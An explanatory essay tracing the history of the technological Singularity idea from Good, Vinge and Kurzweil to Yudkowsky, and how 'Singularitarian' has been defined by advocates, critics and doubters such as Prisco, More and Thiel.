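# The Singularity as forecast and as vision, and what "Singularitarian" means

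## What the Singularity is, and how expecting it differs from wanting it

The technological Singularity is a supposed turning point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change faster than people can follow or predict. "Singularitarian" can mean someone who expects the Singularity or someone who hopes for it, so a person can say "I am a Singularitarian, and I do not believe in the Singularity" without contradicting themselves. Danaylov (2012), in *Giulio Prisco on The Turing Church*, described the Italian physicist and futurist Giulio Prisco in almost those words.

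The sentence is a contradiction only if a Singularitarian is, by definition, someone who thinks a Singularity will happen. The word is also commonly used for someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. Lincoln Cannon (2016), in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, takes it to mean a person who advocates the idea. Advocates often doubt that they will succeed. For example, a campaigner can consistently spend a career on abolishing nuclear weapons while putting the odds of abolition at one in twenty. The sentence can also be consistent because "the Singularity" has several meanings, and a person can reject one while accepting another.

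### From Good to Kurzweil

Most versions of the Singularity rest on an argument the British mathematician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that a machine far surpassing the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could design an even better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

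Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quoted that passage and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He argued that progress would speed up once greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and would include creating still more intelligent entities on a shorter time scale. At that point "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. People might build a superhuman computer, large computer networks might "wake up", people might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. He called superhumanity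 the essence of the Singularity and foresaw only a glut of technical riches without it.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, included people in the process. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his best-known book, describes the Singularity as the culmination of a merger between human thought and human technology, after which there is no distinction between person and machine. The chapter also quotes Good's passage, but stops just before the condition about docility. In *The Singularity Is Near*, a set of questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil broke the process into steps. The merger comes first, with tiny robots at work in the body and brain. Nonbiological intelligence then redesigns itself in ever shorter cycles, and the Singularity arrives when people without enhancements can no longer follow. His 2024 sequel keeps the merger, according to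 The New Republic's *The Prophet*, whose reviewer found the concept "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a quantity grows past every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero from above. Kurzweil's curves have no such point, because they are exponential, and an exponential curve has a finite value at every date, however steep it gets. He concedes this, and says that history would appear to rupture, but only to unenhanced people.

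### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, David Wood, a futurist who calls himself a singularitarian, describes an AGI as having as much common sense and general knowledge as any human, so that it would handle unexpected developments at least as well. Others define AGI by different tests, so a predicted date for it means little unless the forecaster says which test the system must pass.

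Superintelligence goes a step further. It is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight.

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI systems, including its own successors, so that gains lead to further gains. An intelligence explosion is only one possible result. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science writer John Horgan, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reduced the difference between an explosion and a fizzle to a single number, k. An improvement of size δ makes the AI clever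 enough to find new improvements of size kδ. If k stays at 0.5, the gains run δ, δ/2, δ/4 and so on, and never add up to more than 2δ, so the process fizzles. If k stays at 1.5, the tenth round of follow-up gains is about 58 times the size of the original improvement, and the growth continues until something lowers k.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. AI will probably take over the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, since each round takes only as long as training a new model. Chip production will probably come last, because each round requires building new factories. If better software alone cannot sustain an explosion, better software and chip technology together still might.

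Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. It has grown exponentially since 2012, and the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

### Three schools

Yudkowsky sorted the meanings of "Singularity" into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

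The core claim of the accelerating-change school is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to date future inventions fairly precisely. Kurzweil, the standard example, estimates that the rate of innovation doubles every decade. The twenty-first century would then see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of 2000.

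The event-horizon school takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, past which no outsider can see. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, the source of all progress so far, and that the future will then differ in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at its level, and predicting what a superhuman mind will do would likewise require matching its intelligence.

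The core claim of the intelligence-explosion school is Good's loop, in which smarter minds can make themselves even smarter. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process quickly reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim that nobody can predict what such an AI will do. It also assumes that AI will keep to the old human pace of invention, contrary to the strong explosion claim.

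The sorting fits claims better than it fits people. Yudkowsky listed Vinge as the advocate of the event horizon, yet Vinge's 1993 paper also contains a runaway of self-improvement and rests its date on the trend in computer hardware. Still, plenty of people do accept one school's strong claim and reject another's:

- Kurzweil accepts accelerating change and rejects the absolute version of the event horizon. Physicists draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one, he argues, and people can likewise gain real insight into what follows the Singularity.
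- Wood accepts the event horizon and rejects the dating method of accelerating change. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee" are part of his definition, but he sees little use in reading a date off the growth of hardware, because miniaturisation has slowed and breakthroughs in software follow no simple curve.
- Yudkowsky argues for the intelligence explosion and rejects accelerating change. He told Horgan that the changes between 1930 and 1970 were bigger than those between 1970 and 2010, and that nobody can time AI with Moore's law.

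The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar line in the 1998 collection *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He was not at all sure that the future would be unpredictable, even if progress turned nearly vertical and superintelligence arrived. He argued that people will build the first superintelligence and can influence its values, and that a being with that much power will shape the world to fit those values. He asked whether this would mean that there had been no Singularity, or that there had been one but Vinge had mistaken its nature. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not talk past one another. Yudkowsky eventually told Horgan that "Singularity" had become a "suitcase word", with too many incompatible meanings packed into it, and that he had stopped using it.

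### Five questions

People who mean the same thing by "Singularity" can still disagree about whether it is possible, likely, near, or desirable, and about whether anyone should work toward it. If it is impossible, then it is neither likely nor near, and working toward it is pointless. Otherwise, an answer to one of these questions rarely settles another without a further premise.

Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. A reader who thinks governments can restrain a technology would accept that the Singularity is possible but not that it is likely. Vinge also allowed that it might not happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, he wrote, the hardware of 1992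 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and progress in chips might level off before anything "woke up". People would probably remember the period that followed as a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress.

Someone can also think the Singularity is likely without thinking it is near. Yudkowsky said that the only threshold he cared about was the one where AI becomes capable of strong self-improvement, and that nobody could know whether it was near or far because no graph tracked progress towards it. Forecasts also depend on how strange the event has to be. Vinge compared people after the Singularity to goldfish trying to understand modern civilisation. Ted Chu, who has written a book on transhuman potential, wrote in Singularity Weblog's *What Is the Singularity?* that if this is the standard, he could not believe the Singularity is near. Someone with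 a lower standard could look at the same technology and conclude that the Singularity is near.

Whether the Singularity is desirable is a separate question, and the founders of the idea disagreed about it. Good opened his paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge, who expected the same kind of machine, thought the aftermath could be "pretty bad", with physical extinction perhaps not the scariest possibility, and concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil. Kurzweil called it neither utopian nor dystopian. The novelist David Brin, whom Transpolitica quotes, distinguishes a "positive singularity", in which ordinary people can take part in spectacular advances without compulsion, from a "negative singularity", in which technology advances just as far but present-day people would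 loathe the result. Yet in the 1998 comments Brin treated the desirability of a singularity as evidence that it would happen, professing belief in its high likelihood because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". His argument, that humanity needs a rapid growth in wisdom because weapons of mass destruction are spreading, is a reason to want that growth but doesn't make it more likely.

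Whether to work for a Singularity depends on what the work could change. Someone who thinks it is good and certain to come has little reason to work for it, while a person who thinks it likely and dangerous may work very hard, though more to steer it than to bring it about. Yudkowsky's view that outcomes "are not good by default" leads to the second position. Bostrom noticed that the strong event-horizon claim would undercut all such effort, since people who can foresee nothing about what comes after the Singularity cannot aim for a better version of it. Expecting the Singularity to be far off does not rule out working for it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who forecast a distant Singularity in *The Singularity Is Far*, found nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the cause, though he judged that he had little to add himself.

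Expecting and wanting, then, can combine in four ways:

| | Wants it | Does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects it** | Thinks the Singularity is coming and welcomes it. | Thinks it is coming and would rather stop, delay or tame it. |
| **Does not expect it** | Thinks it will probably not come, and still holds it up as a future worth having. | Thinks it will probably not come, and would not miss it. |

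A Singularitarian in the believer's sense can be anywhere in the top row. In the advocate's sense, a Singularitarian is someone in the left-hand column who also acts on their wish for the Singularity. The person in the opening puzzle is at the bottom left, where only the advocate's sense applies. Expectation comes in degrees, so someone who puts the chance at 40 per cent doesn't fit neatly in either row.

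The label, the forecast and the vision call for different evidence. Essays, interviews and definitions can settle how people have used "Singularitarian", but they are poor evidence about what AI will do. When Horgan suggested to Yudkowsky that the Singularity was an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy, Yudkowsky answered that some people will be escapist whatever the facts of computer science are, so their escapism reveals very little about those facts. A self-improving AI's capabilities would either grow rapidly or stall, whatever its admirers had hoped for. Growth models can show which conditions would produce each result, and experiments and economic measurements can help show which conditions hold. Such findings can also inform value judgements, for instance by showing how hard a powerful system is to control. But two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether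 it would be good for people to merge with their machines or take second place to them.

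## How the defining texts use the word "Singularitarian"

Mark Plus, also known as Mark Potts, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the Singularity. Plus belonged to the Extropians, a circle of transhumanists active from the late 1980s. Transhumanists think that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits of mind, body and lifespan.

Sources differ on how Plus worded his definition of a Singularitarian. The *Lexicon of Terms*, an unofficial copy of an Extropian glossary, gives it as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) quotes an earlier definition, without naming its author, in which a Singularitarian is someone who "advocates the idea" that technological advances will bring about a singularity.

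Neither wording comes from a 1991 document. The glossary entry cites Yudkowsky's text, so somebody wrote or rewrote it at least nine years after the coinage. It may be later still, because Max More (2001), who founded and edited the magazine *Extropy*, posted an updated Extropian glossary that December and mentioned "singularitarian" among the obvious words he had yet to add. Yudkowsky's quotation dates from April 2001 at the latest, so "advocates the idea" is probably the older record. The original may well have appeared in *Extropy*. More wrote that most of the glossary's words first appeared there, and Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, lists columns of neologisms in issues 7, 8 and 9, from around the time of the coinage.

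The two wordings differ because a person can believe an idea privately but can advocate it only by arguing for it to others. Under both, the idea is a forecast, so someone who expected a Singularity and dreaded it would qualify, while someone who longed for one but thought it would never come would not. If Plus's definition had remained the only one, "I am a Singularitarian, and I do not believe in the Singularity" would be a contradiction.

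### A word for activists

Plus did little with his word, and Yudkowsky wanted it for a movement. In a remark quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry on Singularitarianism, Yudkowsky later recalled that he "asked Mark Plus for ownership of the word and was granted it", and said that he defined the term to involve activism.

He was already using the word that way in April 1999, when he told the Extropians about a new mailing list for Singularitarians. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described them as people interested in bringing about the Singularity as fast as possible. Subscribers to the Extropians' own list had complained that it had too little discussion of what to do now, that nobody talking there had the resources to act, and that too many posts were poor. The new list was for projects, business plans, money and advice. Its charter excluded philosophy, ethics and the question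 of whether a future is "desirable in principle", and directed people who wanted to debate these back to the Extropians.

Yudkowsky vetted applicants for time, brains, influence or money, and for dedication to the Singularity. He expected to relax the dedication requirement enough to admit "any random millionaire" who thought they might be interested. He said he had no authority over other Singularitarians and no right to decide who was one. Members were supposed to write "Singularitarians think" only after a vote with at least 80 per cent support.

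The name was still in dispute in September 2000, when a member asked for a formal vote on whether to switch to "Singularians". Another correspondent joked that believers should be called "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky, in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal* (2000), told him to wash his mouth out with soap, because this was not a cult. The writer Damien Broderick then suggested "Vernans", after Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was "the physical event in our physical future", not the people who invent, promote or defend the Singularity, and that nobody's opinion counted unless it happened to be right.

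### The Singularitarian Principles

The fullest definition is in the *Principles*, which Yudkowsky dated 1 January 2000 and revised in April 2001. In an early draft he tried to make every principle an absolute test that would work even on a Singularitarian AI, but the tests needed so many hedges that most stopped being interesting. He kept four principles as definitional and offered five more as descriptions of what Singularitarians tend to think. A person could reject most of the nine and still count as a Singularitarian, but someone who fitted none was "almost certainly not a Singularitarian".

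In Yudkowsky's definition, a Singularitarian believes that it is desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technological means, and works to that end. The only belief the definition requires is a value judgement. Under the principle of Activism, he wrote that he was redefining the "arian" to mean "advocate of", in the active sense, rather than "believer in". He also changed the first half of the word, so that "Singularity" meant the event rather than the idea. A Singularitarian was thus someone who "acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", rather than someone who merely thinks it possible or probable.

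This definition fits someone who doubts that a Singularity will happen better than someone who thinks the outcome is already settled. A person who puts the chance at 2 per cent and hopes to raise it to 3 is trying to add one percentage point, as is a person who hopes to raise it from 60 to 61. Someone who puts the chance at zero has nothing to work for, and someone who puts it at 100 per cent has little.

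Yudkowsky assumed that a Singularitarian thinks the Singularity is possible. He introduced the five descriptive principles as opinions that vary independently of "accepting the possibility and desirability of Singularity", a phrase that does not mention probability. He was much more confident than his definition required. He wrote in the preface that "The Singularity is real", and he argued that any species that lasts long enough will eventually create a greater intelligence, if only because evolution would produce one within a million years.

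Other people in the movement were also confident, and they gave dates. According to the *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, most Singularitarians agreed that if there had been no Singularity by 2030, an existential disaster had probably prevented it. It also gave 2040 as the latest date by which it should be possible to create the necessary AI by brute force, with a program that tried out code until something worked. So the early Singularitarians were largely believers as well as advocates, even though the definition they had adopted did not require belief.

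Yudkowsky scored how well the word "Singularitarian" fits a person by how active they are. He gave 25 per cent to someone who helps when an opportunity turns up, 50 to someone who looks for opportunities, and 80 to someone who makes plans and creates opportunities. He did not say what score was enough to qualify. He also allowed for people who had the will to act but lacked the talent or the occasion, since in 2000 activism might "consist simply of waiting for something to do". But he required the will, so someone who only thinks a Singularity would be splendid is not a Singularitarian in his sense.

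The approval can be lukewarm. Yudkowsky accepted as Singularitarians people who advocate only one kind of Singularity, who see it as a means to some greater end, who help out of curiosity, or who think it better than the alternatives but "not something to sing hosannas about". He even accepted people who use "Singularity" to mean drastic change through accelerating technology, without any greater-than-human mind.

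Under the principle he called Singularity, he separated the Singularity-dream from the Singularity-event. The dream is what people picture the future to be: an end to poverty, human minds running on computers, or a horizon beyond which prediction is pointless. The event is what will actually happen, and he expected it to be nothing like the dream. He thought that people's different expectations should hardly affect what they do, because someone who expects only very fast economic growth should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expects everyone to become a god. But he admitted that in practice the dream shapes the people who have it, who start remodelling themselves on the most intelligent being they can imagine.

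Someone who says "I do not believe in the Singularity" may mean that it will not happen, or only that it will not look the way people picture it, which Yudkowsky also believes.

Ultratechnology, the third definitional principle, requires the Singularity to be a natural event with a technological trigger. By Yudkowsky's test, pressing a button is technology and chanting a spell is magic. Someone who expects the Singularity to set off Armageddon may still be a Singularitarian, provided that religion is only their motive and plays no part in the engineering. Someone who wants Armageddon for its own sake should use the name "Armageddonist". Yudkowsky was strict about this because he expected cranks to adopt the word "Singularitarian" once the movement went public.

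Globalism rules out people who want a Singularity only for themselves. Yudkowsky imagined a woman who expects the first person to copy their mind into a computer to win everything and exclude the rest of humanity, and who wants to be that person. Although she is working toward something that would count as a Singularity, he called her a posthumanist, not a Singularitarian. He compared her to a person who wants liberty only for himself, who is not a libertarian and might be just as happy with a dictatorship if he were the dictator. Globalism requires Singularitarians to share everyone else's fate, but it doesn't require them to be kind. They may even expect the Singularity to wipe out the human race and put something better in its place, as long as they expect to die too.

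That case shows how little of the ordinary sense of "desirable" the definition needs, and most people would not call such a person a friend of humanity. It fits badly with the hopeful tone of the descriptive principles, where Yudkowsky set out the vision that he thought held the community together:

- Apotheosis is the hope of endless growth for every human being, in mind, strength of personality and length of life. Yudkowsky said that it could never be a promise, and that it might be unattainable, most likely because superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of people.
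- Solidarity is the claim that humanity's best chance of survival lies in creating the Singularity as fast as possible. Sooner or later someone will build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, he argued, and people can only choose which comes first. Delay would also condemn many people now living to die of old age.
- Intelligence means putting good reasoning above any ideology, including this one. Yudkowsky took it as a safeguard against becoming "a stupid fanatic".
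- Under Independence, each Singularitarian treats the Singularity as a personal goal. If all the others died in an accident, the last one would carry on. A rich Singularitarian who pays another to write an AI is not a patron and earns no gratitude, because each is using the other for a purpose of their own.
- Nonsuppression is a truce over technology. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules, would lead to a short planetwide war, and he still opposed banning it. A ban would leave the field to rogue states and terrorists, and regulators would move on to AI next. He compared it to trying to steer a car by shooting out the tyres.

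Apotheosis is the part of the text closest to the bottom-left corner of the table in the previous section, where a person thinks a future is worth working for but doubts that it will come. Yudkowsky called Apotheosis "the possibility of winning the Grand Prize", and people do try for prizes they don't expect to win.

He did not stand by the text for long, and later moved it to a part of his website named "obsolete". He now opposes building superintelligence, a position that conflicts with both Solidarity and Nonsuppression. The withdrawal is good evidence that the *Principles* no longer express his views, but it does not restore the word's earlier meaning. He had always denied having any special authority to define it, and by then other people were using it in their own ways.

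### Kurzweil, Anissimov and Wood

Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the word to a much larger audience. He defines a singularitarian as someone who understands the Singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life", which does not require activism. One chapter is titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", after John F. Kennedy's "Ich bin ein Berliner".

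Kurzweil's definition doesn't mention belief, but the word "understands" implies it. He uses the word as in "she understands that the ship is sinking", which presupposes that the ship is sinking. Otherwise the definition would include a critic such as John Horgan, who dismissed the Singularity as an escapist fantasy but has presumably understood the idea and thought about what it would mean for him. Kurzweil can hardly have wanted to count him. Kurzweil's singularitarian is therefore someone who believes the Singularity is coming and has considered what it means for their own life, whatever they feel about it. Someone who reads the book, accepts the date of about 2045, and changes their diet to live that long would qualify without having done anything to bring the Singularity about.

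Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, argued for a stricter definition, under which the word refers only to advocating the development of superintelligence. That would exclude the people Yudkowsky had let in who meant accelerating technology in general, as well as many of Kurzweil's readers. An enthusiast for longer lives and cheaper energy who has no opinion about superintelligence could be a singularitarian under Kurzweil's definition but not Anissimov's. The strict definition makes it clear which project a Singularitarian supports but, like Yudkowsky's, doesn't address whether the project will succeed.

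In his "Singularitarian Stance", David Wood claims that AGI is possible, that it could arrive within a few decades, and that the outcome could be extremely good or extremely bad, depending partly on what people do beforehand. Because these claims are about what could happen, someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 20 per cent could accept them all. Wood asks people to take the prospect seriously and act on it, which for him mostly means trying to steer the outcome. His stance doesn't quite match either the believer's or the advocate's sense of "Singularitarian", because it requires less confidence than believing a Singularity is coming and less enthusiasm than working to create one.

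### Looser uses

LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum Yudkowsky founded, records several uses of "Singularitarian" that had spread by 2013. Some people used the word for anyone who predicts a Singularity, which is close to what Plus had meant. Others used it for people with an impact on the Singularity, or linked it with a wish to expand one's mind by merging with technology. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that those who kept to the original activism rename themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

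The wiki's editors also changed their definition. Older drafts shown on the Alignment Forum define Singularitarianism as an ideology centred on the belief that a Singularity is "a desirable and achievable goal for humanity in the near term future". By January 2013 the definition had become "attitudes or beliefs favoring a technological singularity". The older wording excludes anyone who doubts that the goal can be reached soon. The newer wording includes such people, as well as those who favour a Singularity without working towards it, whom Yudkowsky had excluded.

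Popular summaries often combine the senses, describing a Singularitarian as someone who expects a Singularity in the next few decades and also thinks that people should act now to make it go well. This is a fair description of many members of the early movement, but as a definition it leaves unclear whether someone who meets only one of the two conditions counts as a Singularitarian. Much of the confusion over the label concerns such people.

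### How critics use the word

In a 2016 Aeon essay, *Should We Be Afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi said that Singularitarians believe in three dogmas: that some form of artificial superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it, and that the present generation has a primary responsibility to make sure that the Singularity either does not happen or is benign. He contrasted them with "AItheists", who are just as sure that machines will never really think, and he thought both camps were mistaken.

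Floridi's three dogmas do not include wanting a Singularity. Someone who would do anything to prevent one can hold all three, so Floridi's Singularitarian may be exactly the person Yudkowsky's definition was written to exclude. Yudkowsky himself expects superintelligence unless people stop it, and he now campaigns to stop it, so he fits Floridi's description very well and no longer fits the definition he wrote in 2000.

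The charge of "dogma" is about how people hold a belief. Yudkowsky wrote that his principles "surely are not articles of faith", but this proves little, since members of almost any group would say the same. A better answer is that some Singularitarians have said what would show them to be wrong, as Vinge did with his remark about the computing power of neurons. The FAQ's line about 2030, however, supports Floridi's charge. The FAQ suggests a catastrophe as the explanation if that date passes without a Singularity, when the obvious explanation would be that the problem was harder than expected.

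A person can also accept some of the dogmas without the others. Someone can think superintelligence unlikely and still feel responsible for preparing for it, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Wood's stance is of this kind, and he could hold it even if he rejected Floridi's first dogma.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, use the word for one of a set of overlapping ideologies. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argued that the race to build AGI grows out of these ideologies, whose roots go back to twentieth-century eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In this usage, people can be classed as singularitarians because of whom they learned from and what they are building, whether or not they have ever used the word.

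The *Principles* provides good evidence for part of the tree. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that Singularitarianism got its intellectual heritage from transhumanism and Extropianism, and he traced that heritage back through "transhumanist anarchocapitalism" to libertarian science fiction. This supports the links between the T, the E and the S, but not the link to eugenics, for which Gebru and Torres need other evidence.

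In 2023, when the acronym TESCREAL was already circulating, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who come from the left wing of transhumanism, replied with an essay called *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argued that the label resembles a conspiracy theory because it ties together people with very different politics and overlooks a long progressive tradition of thinking about the future. The history of the word "Singularitarian" partly supports their objection. In 2000 the Singularitarians wanted superintelligence as fast as possible and opposed all bans. Some of their intellectual descendants are now building it, while others, including Yudkowsky, want governments to forbid it. Their shared history explains why these people know each other and use the same vocabulary, but it doesn't reliably indicate what any one of them wants.

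### The word in 2025 and 2026

People who talk about a Singularity have long been reluctant to use the label. Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist writer and later a political candidate, observed in Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014) that few people were willing to call themselves Singularitarians. Like Yudkowsky, he defined the word in terms of advocacy. He noted that "singularity" drew far more Google hits than "transhumanism", but still thought "transhumanism" was the better name for the movement.

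The Singularity has since become an ordinary topic for people who run AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had started, and Elon Musk declared in January 2026 that the Singularity had begun. Neither called himself a Singularitarian on those occasions. Wood is unusual in using the word for himself. Critics and their opponents often use other terms. In *The penalty of Adams*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) reviewed two books, one of them Adam Becker's attack on Silicon Valley's plans for the future, under a subtitle that set "transhumanism" against "antihumanism".

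These few examples suggest that "Singularitarian" is now more useful to people describing others than to people describing themselves. The ending "-arian" may put some people off because it suggests a sect, and critics have used it with that in mind. Yudkowsky foresaw another reason in the preface to the *Principles*. He imagined that in the last years before the Singularity, every computer would have a personal AI and everyone who took the Singularity seriously would be trying to do something about it. He asked who would count as a Singularitarian "in that kind of mess". A movement needs a name for its supporters while the thing they support is remote, but Altman wrote as someone who thought the Singularity was under way, and he was describing his company's business.

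The definitions differ in whether a Singularitarian must expect a Singularity, approve of it, or do something about it:

| Definition | Must expect it? | Must approve of it? | Must act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus, as worded in the *Lexicon of Terms* | Yes | No | No |
| The earlier definition that Yudkowsky quoted | Yes | No | Only by arguing that it will happen |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | No, but must think it possible | Yes, at least compared with the alternatives | Yes, to some degree |
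| Kurzweil, 2005 | In effect, yes | No | No, but must reflect on it |
| Anissimov | No | Yes | Yes, by advocating superintelligence |
| Wood | No, but must take it seriously | No | Yes, mostly by steering |
| LessWrong, 2013 | No | Yes | No |
| Loose use for anyone who predicts it | Yes | No | No |
| Floridi, 2016 | Yes | No | Must accept a duty to prevent it or make it safe |
| Gebru and Torres, 2024 | No fixed test; they are naming a tradition | No fixed test | No fixed test |

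## People who keep the label and doubt the forecast

Giulio Prisco is a physicist and computer scientist who began his career at CERN and later became a senior manager at the European Space Agency. In August 2012 Danaylov, who runs a series of interviews about the Singularity, listed the topics of a conversation with him, including why Prisco is a Singularitarian who does not believe in the Singularity. The wording is Danaylov's, but Prisco seems to have accepted it, since he spent part of the interview explaining it. Another topic was the many definitions of the Singularity, so he may have been rejecting only some of them. In his essay "unSingularity", Prisco favoured a slow hike to the future. That is a preference, which someone could share while fearing that change will be fast.

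His later remarks show more clearly that he did not doubt AGI would arrive. Goertzel (2014), in *The Turing Church and Open Source Religion*, interviewed him about the Turing Church, a loose group Prisco founded to spread his ideas about technology and transcendence. Prisco said the wider world now understood that AGI and much longer lives were "just a matter of time", and that transhumanists should therefore pick harder targets. He suggested having uploads, which are human minds running on computers, colonise space. He went further in Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), writing that it seemed evident to him that something smarter will eventually replace today's humanity.

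Giulio Prisco, the best-known Singularitarian who doubts the Singularity, now expects superintelligence. He therefore believes in the Singularity if the term means the arrival of greater-than-human minds, which Vinge called its essence. He can still doubt it only in a narrower sense, such as a sudden break in history.

The people building AI have begun to use "singularity" in a broader sense. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), several of them think the singularity has arrived, meaning the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. If they are right, anyone who thought in 2012 that this would never happen was wrong. Someone who doubted only the sudden break has not yet been proven wrong, because progress can speed up without one.

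### A surge instead of a Singularity

Max More, the transhumanist who edited *Extropy*, also doubted the Singularity, though he was sure that people would build human-level AI at some point and looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself. In 1998 he explained that he did not expect much smarter minds to follow quickly, or think they would transform the world overnight if they did.

He pointed out that the world's people already supply plenty of human-level intelligence, and that cognitive scientists have not yet used theirs to make anyone much smarter. He saw no reason why an AI of the same ability should do better. A human-like mind running at high speed would still have to wait for experimental results and for the slower people it worked with. He thought millions of such minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements, but not a discontinuity.

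More's other argument for expecting "a Surge, not a Singularity" was economic. Even a superintelligence that appeared suddenly would need money and the cooperation of companies, people and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before anyone saw much improvement in productivity, because firms first had to reorganise their work around them.

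The comparison with cognitive scientists is the weaker of these arguments, because engineers can copy an AI, change it and test the result within days, which nobody can do with a brain. The argument about the economy doesn't depend on how smart the machines are, and it has held up better. More's doubts are about speed. He thought superintelligence was possible and desirable, which nearly makes him a Singularitarian in Yudkowsky's sense, but he called himself a transhumanist rather than a Singularitarian.

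Cannon does not call himself a Singularitarian either. He too is a transhumanist, and he says people who hear him speak enthusiastically about Moore's law often assume he must be one. His position is the reverse of Prisco's, because he is happy to talk about the accelerating trends and rejects only the label.

### Thiel and Vinge on a future without it

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who has helped fund research on the Singularity, said "It may not happen" in a 2010 New York Times article that Peterson excerpted in *Singularity University in the New York Times*. But he said many problems required new technologies, and he thought there was "no good future in which it doesn't happen". The newspaper called Thiel a "Singularity devotee", though he did not call himself a Singularitarian in those remarks.

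Thiel's statement that "it may not happen" commits him to very little, since someone who put the chance at 90 per cent could say the same. He commits himself to more by claiming that every good future includes a Singularity, because a good future then can't be more likely than a Singularity. Someone who agrees with him and gives the Singularity a 20 per cent chance must give a bad future at least 80 per cent. Doubt gives such a person a reason to work harder. David Brin had started from a similar premise and concluded that a Singularity was very likely, a conclusion Thiel did not draw.

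Thiel had set out the argument at the 2009 Singularity Summit. He read out a list of dangers and asked the audience to raise their hands for the ones that worried them. A blogger covering the event for The New Atlantis estimated that about 10 per cent worried about robots killing people, 15 per cent about a totalitarian state using technology to oppress its citizens, 20 per cent about a high-technology war in the Middle East, and 30 per cent about runaway biotechnology. About 30 per cent also worried that the Singularity would take too long, a danger that drew laughter and applause. Thiel said that this last danger was perhaps the greatest.

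Thiel reasoned that borrowers as a group can repay their loans only if the economy grows about as much as lenders expected. Americans had once expected to become rich and idle, but he said their real wages had not risen since 1973 and their working hours had gone up. He therefore saw the financial crisis of 2008 as a crisis of technology, and said that global stability depended on a "Good Singularity".

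The blogger compared this to a poker player who insists that a pair of threes should beat a flush because he has already promised his winnings to his landlord. The comparison is fair if Thiel meant that growth will come because people have counted on it, but not if he meant only that they will be in trouble without it. When the blogger asked what would happen once growth reached its limits, Thiel conceded that there might be another collapse and said that people would have to deal with it then. This weakens his argument for hurrying, because if a collapse is coming anyway, faster growth may only postpone it.

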